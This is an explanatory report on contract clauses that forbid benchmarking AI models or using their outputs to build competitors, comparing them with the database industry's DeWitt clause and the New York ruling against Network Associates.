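# Contract bans on benchmarking AI models and on using them to build competitors

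## How contracts govern the use of AI models

Companies that offer AI models attach a contract to them, usually standard terms of service that customers must accept to use the model and cannot negotiate. Most of the contract covers ordinary matters such as payment and privacy. Many providers also include a competitive-use ban, which forbids customers from using the service or its output to develop a competing model, product or service. Some include a benchmark restriction, which forbids performance tests or the publication of their results, or sets conditions on them. Database companies have written benchmark restrictions since the 1980s. The best-known version, called the DeWitt clause, bans publishing results without the vendor's approval.

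Outsiders learn what a model can do mostly by using it. A customer who is not allowed to test a model or report the results has to rely on the developer's claims about its abilities. The people best equipped to test a model often work for companies building their own models.

### Models, outputs and tests

A developer can offer a hosted model, which it keeps on its own computers and uses to answer requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Alternatively, it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with good enough hardware can then run a copy, as people did with Meta's Llama 2. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found that 12 of 30 developers released the weights of their main models.

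People use a hosted model through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets software send requests and receive answers. A shop's website, for instance, might pass each customer's question to a model through the API and display the reply. Anything the model returns, such as a poem, a picture or code, is called its output.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers can use to compare different models. For example, a benchmark might have 500 programming problems and score a model by the share for which its code runs correctly. Capability elicitation is the attempt to find the most a model can do, using better prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A tester might give the model ten tries at each of the same problems and a tool for running its code, and might find that it solves many problems it failed the first time.

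Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it learns some of the other's abilities. For example, a start-up might put 100,000 questions to a large model and train a small one to imitate the answers. To the provider, this can look a lot like benchmarking, because both involve long runs of scripted requests.

### How the terms become a contract

Providers make it easy to agree to their terms. Individuals agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using the service. Businesses enter a separate services agreement with OpenAI (May 2025 version) by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form or using the service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect when the customer first consents electronically or gets access, whichever comes earlier.

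Clicking to accept a provider's terms is the firmest basis for a contract. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a 2006 article by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, who found that every court to consider the matter had enforced terms accepted by a click. Someone who used the service without clicking to accept can more easily argue that they never saw the terms. Someone who never dealt with the provider, such as a student who downloads model answers posted by a stranger, generally has no contract with it.

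The contract that applies depends on how the user accesses the model. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover its chat products for individuals, while its commercial terms cover the API. OpenAI divides its customers the same way. Google applies its general terms to consumer services, but most of its paid enterprise products and developer APIs have their own terms, according to Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms*.

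For anyone testing a model, the business terms usually matter more than the terms for individual users, because typing 500 programming problems into a chat window by hand is impractical and the individual terms restrict automation. OpenAI forbids individual users to extract output "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic forbids them to use bots or scripts unless they use an API key or have its permission.

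A usage policy (or acceptable use policy) supplements the main contract by listing things that users may not do with the model, such as running scams or writing malware. Klyman found 127 distinct prohibitions across the 30 developers. The policy binds users because the main contract incorporates it. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, incorporate its usage policy, so a customer who breaks the policy breaks the contract. Klyman points out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its intended uses, is not binding in this way, even if it lists uses the developer considers out of scope.

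Downloadable model weights come with a licence from the developer, usually framed as a copyright licence, to copy and run the model on certain conditions. One licence can come to cover many models, because people modify a released model and pass the result on under the same conditions. By 2024 more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, carried Meta's Llama 2 licence.

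Large customers sometimes sign their own order form. OpenAI gives the order form priority over its standard agreement where the two conflict, so a customer with enough bargaining power could in principle negotiate testing rights that the standard terms don't include, but an individual researcher paying by credit card could not.

Then there is the question of who may change the terms, and the answer is nearly always the provider. For individuals, OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that do them material harm and applies all others as soon as it posts them. Anthropic revises its consumer terms at its discretion and treats continued use as agreement. Business customers do somewhat better:

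- Anthropic's changes to its commercial terms take effect 30 days after posting, or at once where a change in the law prompted them, and do not apply retroactively.
- OpenAI gives businesses 30 days' notice of changes that it judges, "in its sole judgment", to affect them materially. Its updates mostly do not reach order forms that both sides have already signed.

So a testing project that complies with the terms in March may breach them by June, without the testers having changed anything.

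Newman and Sawicki have measured how common such arrangements are. Between January and May 2025 they collected the terms of 86 generative AI tools, drawn from a venture-capital firm's ranking of popular AI websites and a law firm's list of products that its clients wanted to track. All 86 tools had terms. In 76 of them (88%), the provider expressly reserved the sole power to change the terms, and 47 sets of terms allowed changes without meaningful notice. Most American courts enforce such clauses, though some do not. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that one company's power to rewrite its terms made its arbitration agreement illusory, and so not binding.

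Forty-seven of the 86 tools (55%) also came with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An earlier survey found such clauses in 66% of online terms in other industries. Of the 47 clauses, 28 let the parties take intellectual-property disputes to court, and 8 allowed suits seeking only a court order.

Newman and Sawicki's study is less useful for the clauses at issue here because it did not count competitive-use bans or benchmark restrictions. It also left out the cloud AI platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and several products for large businesses, although a lot of serious testing happens on these services. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) fills a small part of the gap. It examines the November 2025 consumer terms for customers in the European Union of only six chat services, though these include the best-known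 ones. It found that every provider except the Chinese company DeepSeek prohibited training on outputs.

### What a provider can do about a breach

A provider that suspects a breach can start with a mild response, such as a warning, which requires no contract clause. It can also limit the number of queries the account can make, which Klyman lists among the usual penalties. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the company may also remove content or limit access to particular features.

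Providers also have broad discretion to suspend customers. Anthropic may suspend a business customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer is violating the competitive-use ban, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice. OpenAI may suspend a business that violates its agreement, without prior notice where that is reasonably necessary, but it must allow 30 days to fix a breach before it terminates the contract. Anthropic may end a business contract with 30 days' notice, even if the customer has not breached it.

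Individuals have even less protection. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend their access at any time without notice. OpenAI acts when it "determines" that a user has broken the terms, and any appeal also goes to OpenAI. None of the six providers that Pandit and colleagues studied told users which violations lead to suspension and which to termination.

The remaining remedies require somebody else's decision. To win damages, a provider has to persuade an arbitrator or a judge that the customer broke the contract and that the breach cost it money. The provider's own contract may also limit what it can recover. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with no exception for breaches of the competitive-use ban. Read literally, these terms mean that a company that spent $5,000 on API access in that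 period and trained a rival model on the answers would owe Anthropic at most $5,000 for breaking the contract. In OpenAI's business agreement, by contrast, the exclusion of lost profits does not protect a customer who breaks the use restrictions, and the 12-month cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, which might well include deliberate distillation.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, for instance to stop selling a model trained on another company's outputs. If a judge grants one, it could be worth far more than capped damages to a provider facing a new competitor. Anthropic's terms let both sides seek an injunction despite the arbitration clause, and OpenAI's arbitration clause exempts requests for orders against "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

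Suspension matters most for a hosted service because the provider can do it alone. The model runs on the provider's machines, so cutting a customer off takes little more than a change to an account. The customer then has to go to a judge or an arbitrator, with very little to win. OpenAI limits its liability to individual users to $100 or what they paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic sets the same limit but counts only the previous six months. A university group that loses its account a week before a deadline is unlikely to spend months in arbitration to recover $100.

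A clause can therefore change what people do even if no court would ever uphold it. The provider only has to believe that someone has breached the clause, and it may sometimes be mistaken, because a benchmark and a distillation run can look alike.

Suspending a customer's account cannot retrieve outputs the customer has already saved or remove a published benchmark score. It also cannot stop a user from running downloaded weights, because the copy is on the user's own hardware. A developer that wants to enforce a weight licence against an unwilling user has to go to court.

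### Four acts that a term may forbid

These terms can restrict four different things a customer might do, and a provider that forbids one often doesn't restrict the others. A company that sends 500 programming problems through a rival's API to see how many the model solves has run a test. If it puts the score on its website, it has published a result. If it trains its own model on the solutions, it has trained on outputs. If it sells a coding assistant that competes with the rival's, it has built a rival product, whether or not it used any outputs to build it.

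Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use a preview product for evaluation and testing but forbid them from disclosing its output to third parties. Any other use requires Google's written permission. Google exempts some models on its enterprise platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. Where the restriction applies, a tester could arguably still publish a score, since the model did not generate it, but could not share the answers behind it, which makes the score hard to check.

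Training on outputs is also distinct from building a rival product. OpenAI forbids businesses to use outputs to develop competing AI models, but lets them use outputs to train programs such as an email sorter if they keep them in-house. Anthropic forbids business customers to access its services to build a competing product or service, and gives training competing models as one example, so a company could break that ban without training on any outputs.

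A project can fall into more than one of these categories. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibits customers from using the service to develop competing models. A developer might benchmark Gemini to find out where its own model falls behind, then fix those weaknesses without training on Gemini's outputs. Google could still argue that the developer used the service to develop a competitor.

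## The DeWitt clause in database software

In the early 1980s, several companies began selling relational databases, which store records in tables and let users ask almost any question about them. An airline could use one to find every passenger with a seat on a certain flight. Some of these products were much slower than others, and buyers had no standard way to tell which.

### The Wisconsin Benchmark

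In 1981 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, began designing a test to measure DIRECT, an experimental database machine his group had built. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, a chapter he drafted around 1990, he recalled that the few benchmarks that existed when he began were each tied to one application and hard to interpret.

DeWitt and two colleagues, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, made up tables of up to 10,000 rows. They controlled the pattern of the values, so they knew in advance how many rows each query should return. They timed the queries one by one, with nobody else using the machine. Their 1983 paper, *Benchmarking Database Systems*, reported the times for several commercial products by name, including Oracle, INGRES and the IDM 500 database machine.

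Oracle did badly. Without an index to speed up the search, it took 194 seconds to find 100 rows in a table of 10,000, while the other systems took between 15 and 53 seconds. Finding the smallest value in each of 100 groups took about 24 minutes on Oracle and about 8 on the slowest of the other systems. A join, which matches the rows of one table to the rows of another, took more than 300 minutes on both Oracle and the IDM 500, but about 2 minutes on the commercial version of INGRES. Oracle performed respectably when adding a single row.

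These figures come from the group's December 1983 technical report. In the conference version of the paper, Bitton and colleagues compared only INGRES and the IDM 500.

DeWitt told the trade magazine eWEEK that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, then called DeWitt's department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy" (Dyck, 2002, *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*). The university refused. "Everybody soon inserted this clause", DeWitt said, referring to a licence term against publishing performance figures. He said in 2002 that IBM still did not have one.

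DeWitt's earlier chapter has a milder version, in which the chief executive of an unnamed company repeatedly contacted the department chair to complain that the group had not represented his product fairly. The chapter includes no demand to fire anyone. The two accounts are compatible, but the famous line is DeWitt's memory, some twenty years later, of something Ellison said to somebody else.

Other parts of the story are less well supported. Justin Olsson and Reynold Xin of the data company Databricks wrote that Oracle created the first such clause at Ellison's behest, quoting Wikipedia. The claim that Ellison also banned Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates is best treated as hearsay, because Dan Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking their database* introduces it with "it's also said" and DeWitt did not mention it to eWEEK.

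The group tested Oracle with about 50 kilobytes of working memory, which raises the question of whether the test was fair. They had wanted to give it a megabyte, but Oracle would not run reliably with that much. They had found that commercial INGRES ran about equally fast with a small allowance and a large one. They also pointed out that a simple search reads each page of the table only once, so more memory could hardly help.

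Oracle's rivals had helped to prepare their own products, which would have been a better ground for complaint. The maker of the IDM 500 lent the group hardware and helped run its tests, and staff at the company behind commercial INGRES helped set that system up. The group thanked two people at Tektronix, an electronics company, for help with Oracle. Even so, Oracle could join two tables only by comparing every row of one with every row of the other, and expert tuning would not have changed that.

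### What the clause forbids

*The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) quotes Microsoft's licence for its database, SQL Server: "You may not disclose the results of any benchmark test" to a third party without Microsoft's prior written approval. Oracle has a similar ban on disclosing "results of any Program benchmark tests without Oracle's prior written consent", as quoted in the software company Cube's 2022 compilation of terms from several dozen database vendors.

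Both clauses allow private testing. A bank choosing between two databases can run its own workload on each and buy the faster one. But it breaches the licence if it tells anyone outside the bank what it found, whether in a conference talk or an email to another bank. Other banks therefore have to repeat the tests themselves.

Some vendors go further and ban the test itself, even if the customer only wants the results for its own information. People often call these terms DeWitt clauses too. Luu quotes a Salesforce agreement that bars customers from accessing its services to monitor the services' performance "or for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Elastic Cloud and Cloudera had similar terms in Cube's list. Luu was told not to use one cloud product at all because people in the same office worked on cloud infrastructure and using it might appear improper.

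A clause about one product can also stop people from publishing tests of another. Around 2001 Randy Kennedy, research director of the testing firm Competitive Systems Analysis, compared the operating systems Windows 2000 and Windows NT by running SQL Server on both. According to Computerworld's *Microsoft gets tough with independent testers*, Microsoft engineers spent five days with Kennedy refining the method and tuning the hardware and software, but the results didn't change. Microsoft then reminded him of the SQL Server licence. When he persisted, it threatened legal action, and he gave in.

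Microsoft objected to his hardware and drivers and to his use of a database to test an operating system. It said things would have gone differently if he had shown it his methods before testing. It also said its engineers had not known about the clause.

The finding came out anyway. *The Redmond menace*, a column in the trade magazine InfoWorld, reported that SQL Server 7 had run nearly twice as fast on the older system. Kennedy had no plans to sue, and according to Cem Kaner, a computer scientist and lawyer whom Computerworld interviewed, nobody had yet taken a benchmark clause to court. (Courts and legislators have since limited some publication bans.)

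### Effects on research and on buyers

Researchers who compare their system with a commercial one often hide the product's name. In *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, Olsson and Xin call the clause a primary reason so many papers use labels such as "DBMS-X". A reader of such a paper learns that the new method beats some commercial product but cannot check the claim or use it to choose a database.

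Some authors also obscure their numbers. A reader's comment under Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes a blogger who timed queries on PostgreSQL, Oracle and SQL Server but published the results in invented units that nobody could compare across products. Readers could still see which way of writing a query was fastest within each database, which was the blogger's subject. According to Cube, some people never run benchmarks because they know they couldn't publish the results.

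Buyers could also get figures from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a non-profit body that vendors and others founded in 1988 to define standard database benchmarks and publish the results. Its members are mainly hardware and software companies, with some market researchers, consultants and universities. The TPC grew indirectly out of DeWitt's benchmark, which prompted a group led by the computer scientist Jim Gray to write one they thought was closer to real business use. The TPC based its first test on part of that group's benchmark. About 25 people contributed to it, and Digital Review (1999) recounts that they published under the name "Anon et al." to avoid needing approval from the lawyers of five companies.

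Under the TPC's system, a company tests its own product and submits the result, along with details of the machine and its cost. The TPC can withdraw results that break its rules, as it did in July 2000 with a record SQL Server result of about 227,000 transactions a minute. Microsoft had been advertising that result for five months, according to Computerworld's *Benchmarking Group Withdraws Microsoft SQL Rating* (2000). But a vendor who expects a poor result can choose not to submit one. The vendor's experts also tune the system in ways few customers would. Another reader of Ozar's post quotes Rich Niemiec, who writes books about Oracle performance, as saying that one of the fastest Oracle results relied on 17 undocumented settings.

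Most of the evidence on how much harm the clause has done is anecdotal, though a few observations go somewhat further. Nobody seems to have counted the suppressed tests or estimated what buyers lost as a result.

When eWEEK and PC Magazine tested five databases in 2002, the editors believed that no computer publication had printed a database benchmark run on the same hardware since 1993. OSNews quotes eWEEK's complaint that vendors "routinely use no-benchmarking clauses" to block results they dislike. Nine years is a long gap for a product that large companies depend on, but eWEEK's *Putting Database Performance to the Test* also says these tests are among the hardest a lab can do, so the effort required may explain much of the gap. The clauses evidently did not make publication impossible, since the magazines named Oracle and SQL Server.

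Ozar notes that open-source databases carry no such clause and that people publish benchmarks of them all the time, while benchmarks of closed products are rare. This suggests that the clause may discourage people from publishing benchmarks, although open-source databases are also free to install, which would lead to more tests anyway.

DeWitt's own experience is better evidence, because he saw how vendors responded both when he compared named products and when he did not. After the 1983 results, vendors began what he calls "benchmark wars", publishing new figures with each release and fixing the weaknesses that the tests had exposed. The large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared, and he thinks customers clearly gained. Wary after that experience, he and his colleagues designed two benchmarks for databases with many simultaneous users, but published results for only one system with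 each. Vendors ignored them. DeWitt concluded that vendors respond only to comparisons of named products, which the clause prevents outsiders from publishing.

DeWitt is hardly a neutral judge of his own benchmark's importance. If the clause did spread "soon" after 1983, databases were improving while it spread, and the pressure to improve came from vendors' own published figures. The clause may have done more to deprive buyers of reliable information than to slow the development of faster databases.

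### The misleading-test defence

Vendors say the clause protects buyers from bad tests. A reader from the vendor side told Moran that it prevents people from spreading poor results caused by "intentional or accidental poor configuration". A vendor that has to approve results can first check that the tester set the system up properly. Moran, who tuned SQL Server for a living, agreed that poor configuration was a real problem. Adding or removing one index can change a result dramatically, and a tester with an agenda could make a subtle mistake on purpose. He also warned that a benchmark measures one workload, so a buyer whose application works differently may learn little from it.

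In an eWEEK test reported in *Server Databases Clash* (Dyck, 2002), IBM's DB2 database slowed sharply once the load passed 550 simulated users. The magazine could reproduce the drop but could not explain it, even after several rounds of email with IBM's performance staff. IBM then rebuilt the test on a smaller machine in its Toronto laboratory, using the magazine's data, code and configuration files. According to eWEEK's *Database Server Clash Revisited*, IBM never saw the drop, even when it tried to cause it. So a careful, neutral tester had published a weakness that may have been peculiar to its own set-up.

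The same episode also provides the best argument against the clause. IBM could investigate because eWEEK had published everything needed to repeat the test, and readers could then see both results. The blog Curated SQL makes the general case that testers should publish their configuration so that others can check it, and that readers should ignore anyone who refuses. This approach doesn't require a vendor's permission. However, buyers may act on a wrong figure before it is corrected, and someone has to pay for the second test. IBM had a strong reason to pay, as most vendors would after a bad result.

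Microsoft's conduct also fits poorly with the defence. Kennedy let Microsoft correct his configuration, which is supposedly the purpose of the clause, and Microsoft blocked him after the corrections made no difference. Computerworld also reports that Microsoft dropped the restriction from its email server, Exchange 2000. A product manager explained that there was little risk of anyone running and publicising a benchmark, partly because no good standard tool existed. If Microsoft's main worry had been inaccurate tests, the lack of a good tool would have been a reason to keep the clause.

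Mark Callaghan, a database engineer who writes the blog Small Datum, concedes that benchmarking is hard and that people will get it wrong. But in his post *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021), he says vendors argue in bad faith when they defend the clause on the grounds that bad benchmarks mislead customers, because vendors have not always pursued the truth in their own benchmarks. Moran set out the vendors' case but also favoured dropping the clause.

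IBM had already found a compromise in the licence that Luu quotes, which lets customers publish benchmark results if they disclose their complete method, install the latest fixes and follow IBM's tuning advice. These conditions address most of the vendors' stated concerns without letting IBM veto publication.

### Terms that let the vendor test back

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers test its services and publish the results if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test. Customers must also agree that Amazon may test their own products and publish those results, regardless of those products' terms. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) likens this to copyleft, the open-source rule that anyone who distributes a modified program must share it on the same terms. Others call it a "DeWitt Embrace Clause".

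Suppose that a database company with a DeWitt clause publishes a chart in which its product beats one of Amazon's. By doing so, it agrees that Amazon may publish a chart in reply, despite the clause. To keep its own product out of such charts, the company has to avoid publishing comparisons with Amazon's products. A university can publish the same chart without giving anything up, because it has no product for Amazon to test.

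The AWS term may not override another product's restrictions. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, that depends on contract law and on who is bound by which terms. A vendor that uses AWS has at least accepted the condition itself, but an independent consultant who tests AWS cannot waive a database company's rights.

Other cloud companies wrote stricter versions. Under a Microsoft agreement that Callaghan quotes, a company that offers a competing service waives its own restrictions on benchmarking and competitive use by using Microsoft's service, even if it never tests anything. Google added its term in October 2020. In the wording Cube recorded, customers could test freely, but to publish the results they needed Google's written consent, had to give Google the details needed to repeat the test, and had to let Google test their products in return. Testing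 on behalf of another very large cloud provider also required Google's consent.

### Databricks and Snowflake

In November 2021 Databricks announced a record on a TPC benchmark for large-scale data analysis and said it had run the benchmark 2.7 times as fast as its rival Snowflake, with 12 times better performance for the price. Snowflake published different results for the same test and said the two were comparable on price and performance, but Databricks stood by its numbers. Callaghan was pleased that Snowflake invited anyone to repeat its result by signing up, spending about $300 and clicking a few buttons.

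Both companies had banned benchmarks until then. In its acceptable use policy, Snowflake (2018) prohibited customers from benchmarking its service, even privately. A customer could easily miss the ban there. Callaghan, for example, looked at Snowflake's terms of service from early November 2021 and found no DeWitt clause.

Databricks dropped its ban during the quarrel. Olsson and Xin admitted that the company had included the clause because it was the industry standard, and they urged competitors to drop theirs. Databricks replaced it with a reciprocal term worded almost exactly like Amazon's, except that it did not let customers publish results for beta services. Snowflake followed two days later with a new policy dated 10 November. The policy let customers test the service and publish the results, provided they included everything needed to repeat the test (Snowflake 2021). Snowflake did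 not ask for the right to test customers' products in return.

By May 2024, Snowflake had added a requirement that customers share their results with the company "reasonably in advance" of publishing them, and Snowflake (2025) kept that rule. Advance notice lets Snowflake look for mistakes and prepare a reply, but the company cannot stop publication unless the test involves a preview feature.

Smaller vendors did the same. SingleStore's *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking* invites anyone to test its database and discuss the results openly. PlanetScale, which had banned benchmarking for competitive purposes, now permits publication on reciprocal terms. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* sets out the conditions, which include good faith and a "fair and transparent methodology". PlanetScale could therefore dispute a result it dislikes by challenging the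 methodology.

### Which large vendors still have the clause

The most recent dated wording for the main vendors is as follows.

| Vendor | May a customer publish test results? | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only with Oracle's written consent | June 2022, Cube |
| Microsoft SQL Server | Only with Microsoft's written approval | June 2022, Cube |
| Google Cloud | Only with Google's written consent, details for repeating the test, and a right for Google to test back | June 2022, Cube |
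| AWS | Yes, if Amazon may test back | 2026, ConductAtlas |
| Databricks | Yes, with details for repeating the test, if Databricks may test back; not for beta services | June 2022, Cube |
| Snowflake | Yes, with advance notice and details for repeating the test; not for previews | February 2025, Snowflake |

AWS and Snowflake can therefore be counted as open to published tests. The wording for Oracle and SQL Server is four years old, but it would be surprising if either had dropped the clause since. Microsoft's clause barely changed between 2003 and 2022, even though DeWitt went to work there. In a 2018 comment on Ozar's post, he wrote that he and several colleagues in the SQL Server group had thought Microsoft should drop it, but nobody pushed the issue. Google's position is harder to guess, because its restriction is much newer and the company had already accepted the idea of repeatable,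 reciprocal tests. Anyone publishing a test of one of these three products in 2026 should read the current licence first.

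## Restrictions on benchmarking in AI providers' terms

Some AI companies, most clearly Luma AI, Cognition and Fireworks AI, have put terms much like the DeWitt clause in their contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are far larger, restrict what customers may build with their models but do not list benchmarking among the forbidden uses.

### Which providers restrict benchmarks

Luma AI makes models that generate images and video. Its *API Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to "conduct, facilitate, or publish" performance benchmarks or competitive analyses without Luma's prior written consent. Customers may still test the models privately, but only for their own use in connecting them to their software. An advertising agency building a video editor could therefore time Luma's models on 50 typical requests before committing to them. A magazine that wanted to run the same requests for an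 article would need Luma's consent first, because it isn't building software that uses the models.

Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover use of Luma outside the API, forbid users to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". The clause has no procedure for requesting consent, although Luma can agree to exceptions in an individual order. It does not forbid private performance tests, but the same list of restrictions bans security testing and most automated tools, which would make a large test difficult.

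Cognition sells Devin, an AI agent that writes software. Under Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), customers may not "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information". The same list of restrictions forbids customers to build competing products or train AI models on outputs unless Cognition approves in writing. The list does not mention approval for benchmarks, so a customer who wanted to publish one would have to negotiate an exception.

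Fireworks AI charges customers to use open-weight models, mostly made by other developers, that it runs on its computers. Its terms dated July 2026, as quoted in ConductAtlas's *Acceptable Use Restrictions*, forbid using the service "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service". The quoted words don't limit the ban to benchmarks run for competitive purposes, although ConductAtlas's machine-written summary describes it that way. Read literally, the terms bar an ordinary customer from privately measuring whether Fireworks is fast enough.

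It is less clear whether the Fireworks clause covers tests of the models themselves. Someone who sent 500 programming problems to a Llama model on Fireworks could argue they were benchmarking Llama, not "the Service". They could also avoid the dispute by running the same weights on other hardware, which a customer of Luma or Cognition can't do.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement lists nine things customers may not do, and neither running nor publishing benchmarks is among them. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI updated the agreement on 1 December 2025, so the current version is worth checking before a large test.

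Anthropic's commercial terms for customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, list fewer restrictions. The August 2025 version, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, forbids customers from building competing products, reverse engineering or duplicating the services, or helping anyone else do so. Both companies' terms give customers ownership of the outputs, which makes it easier to publish the answers used to calculate a benchmark score.

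Anthropic's consumer terms require any use of the services "for evaluation purposes" to be personal and non-commercial. This appears to refer to free trials rather than benchmarking, because the sentence before it is about letting people try the services for a limited time or with limited features.

The other large providers may have different rules. If Google still requires written consent to publish tests of its cloud services, that rule could cover a Gemini model sold through Google Cloud. Someone who tests Claude through Bedrock has to consider AWS's test-back term as well as Anthropic's terms.

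Anyone comparing models from several providers has to check and comply with each provider's terms, since the others' terms can't be inferred from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Design Arena, a site that ranks AI models, links to the terms of 17 providers, including xAI, Mistral and Cohere, in its *Model Provider Terms of Service*. If one provider refused to allow publication, its models could be missing from such a ranking.

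The table sets out the terms that deal with benchmarks most directly, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

| Contract | Private performance tests | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Luma AI, API terms, April 2026 | Allowed for the customer's own integration; otherwise only with consent | Only with written consent |
| Luma AI, general terms, May 2026 | No specific ban | Banned |
| Cognition, enterprise terms, January 2026 | No specific ban | Banned |
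| Fireworks AI, July 2026, quoted by ConductAtlas | Banned | No separate rule |
| OpenAI, business agreement, May 2025 | Not among the listed restrictions | Not among the listed restrictions |
| Anthropic, commercial terms, August 2025 | Not among the listed restrictions | Not among the listed restrictions |

None of these benchmark clauses applies only to competitors, and none follows IBM and Snowflake in allowing publication if the tester discloses the method.

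Luma's API terms also forbid customers to put outputs into an "evaluation dataset" or other data used to develop or improve any AI model. This could restrict researchers who aren't benchmarking Luma. For example, a university group might generate 1,000 Luma videos to test whether a detector can tell them from real footage. The group would appear to need permission if it used the results to improve the detector, even though it isn't scoring Luma's quality or building a rival.

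### How the AI terms differ from the DeWitt clause

The DeWitt clauses in Microsoft's and Oracle's licences cover the results of benchmark tests. Cognition's terms and Luma's general terms are broader because they also cover "performance information". That would include a blog post complaining that Devin spent 40 minutes on a bug and then failed to fix it, even though the post isn't a benchmark. But Cognition's clause is narrower than Microsoft's in forbidding only public disclosure, so one bank could apparently email its findings to another.

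Both kinds of clause bind the customer who accepted the contract. Luma AI's API terms also forbid customers from letting their own users publish benchmarks. If a company builds a video app on Luma and one of the app's users, who may never have seen Luma's terms, posts a comparison, the company is responsible as though it had posted the comparison itself. Luma can then tell the company to suspend that user within 48 hours.

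Luma's API customers can ask for consent, as Oracle's customers could, but the API terms set no deadline for an answer and do not list the grounds on which Luma may refuse. Database buyers could at least consult the TPC's results, whereas Luma's terms offer no approved test, so a buyer who wants figures may have to rely on private tests or on what Luma publishes.

The largest difference is that the provider of a hosted model can see a test while it is running. DeWitt's group tested Oracle's database on a computer the company did not control, so Oracle could do little until the results came out. Luma AI reserves the right to monitor everything users send and receive. Its API terms let it suspend a customer without notice if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the benchmark restriction. They also allow suspension for "abnormal usage patterns" or unusual traffic, which might well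 include several thousand scripted requests sent overnight. Luma could therefore stop a test before it produced any results to publish.

When an API customer's access ends, Luma can require the customer to destroy stored API responses. A researcher who had already posted a score might then have to delete the videos behind it, and could not generate new ones to answer a challenge. Cognition requires departing customers to delete its software and documentation, but it counts outputs as the customer's data, so a tester could keep them.

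A provider that can see a test being run on its model can also see the questions. Benchmark designers often keep questions secret, because a model trained on them could score well without being better at the task. Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' inputs, and OpenAI promises not to do so unless the customer agrees. Luma makes a similar promise for its API, but its general terms allow it to train on what users submit, even if they pay. A tester with secret prompts should therefore avoid an ordinary Luma account.

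Providers have these powers because they host the model, not because the product is AI. Snowflake also runs its database on computers it controls and could cut off a customer in the middle of a test. Someone who runs downloaded weights is in much the same position as DeWitt was.

### *People v. Network Associates*

The best-known American ruling on a benchmark restriction concerned McAfee antivirus and firewall software. The seller, Network Associates, put a notice on many of its disks and on its download page, telling customers to read the licence agreement and then listing "other rules and regulations". These included bans on disclosing benchmark results without the company's written approval and on publishing reviews without its consent.

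In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including Network Associates' Gauntlet. The magazine had apparently asked for permission and been refused. Gauntlet did poorly, and Network Associates protested, quoting the notice. The state later alleged in a lawsuit that the company had demanded a correction or retraction (Dyck 2002, *State Standing Up for Users*).

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated, and in September 2001 the company's lawyers told his office that the company had dropped the notice and had never enforced it. His investigators found similar wording still in use in January 2002, and the state sued the next month. The company defended itself partly by producing other software firms' licences with similar bans.

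The court ruled for the state in January 2003. FindLaw reproduces the opinion as *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*. Judge Marilyn Shafer relied on two New York laws that allow the attorney general to act against deceptive business practices. Her reasoning depended on how the notice fitted with the licence:

1. The notice told customers to read the licence agreement.
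2. The licence agreement did not restrict benchmarks or reviews, and it said that it was the entire agreement between the parties.
3. A customer who read both could reasonably conclude that the "rules and regulations" were not part of the contract.
4. The customer might then think that the restrictions came from a law or from some outside body, which was false.

Network Associates objected that nobody had shown that any customer was misled. The judge replied that the state needed to show only that the wording could deceive people.

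The judge permanently barred the company from selling software with the notice. She also required it to tell the attorney general at least 30 days before using any other language that restricted the publication of tests or reviews. The company argued that this second requirement was a prior restraint on its free speech, but the judge rejected that argument. The state had asked for a penalty of 50 cents for each copy sold with the notice, and she ordered the company to count those copies before she decided on any penalty.

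Commentators read the ruling differently. *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says the court found the ban on reviews and benchmarks unenforceable but did not explain why. A New York Law Journal analysis, reprinted by FindLaw as *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), says the court did not go so far as to hold such bans unenforceable in themselves. The attorney general had asked for that broader ruling, arguing that the clause illegally restricted reviewers.

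The narrower reading is more convincing. The opinion calls the wording "not merely unenforceable", but the obvious explanation is that the licence excluded any terms outside it. A company could avoid that problem by moving the ban into the licence. Luma and Cognition put theirs in the contract, among the other restrictions, so a customer has little reason to think the ban comes from the government. The ruling also came from a trial court, and its order applied only to Network Associates, which said it would appeal.

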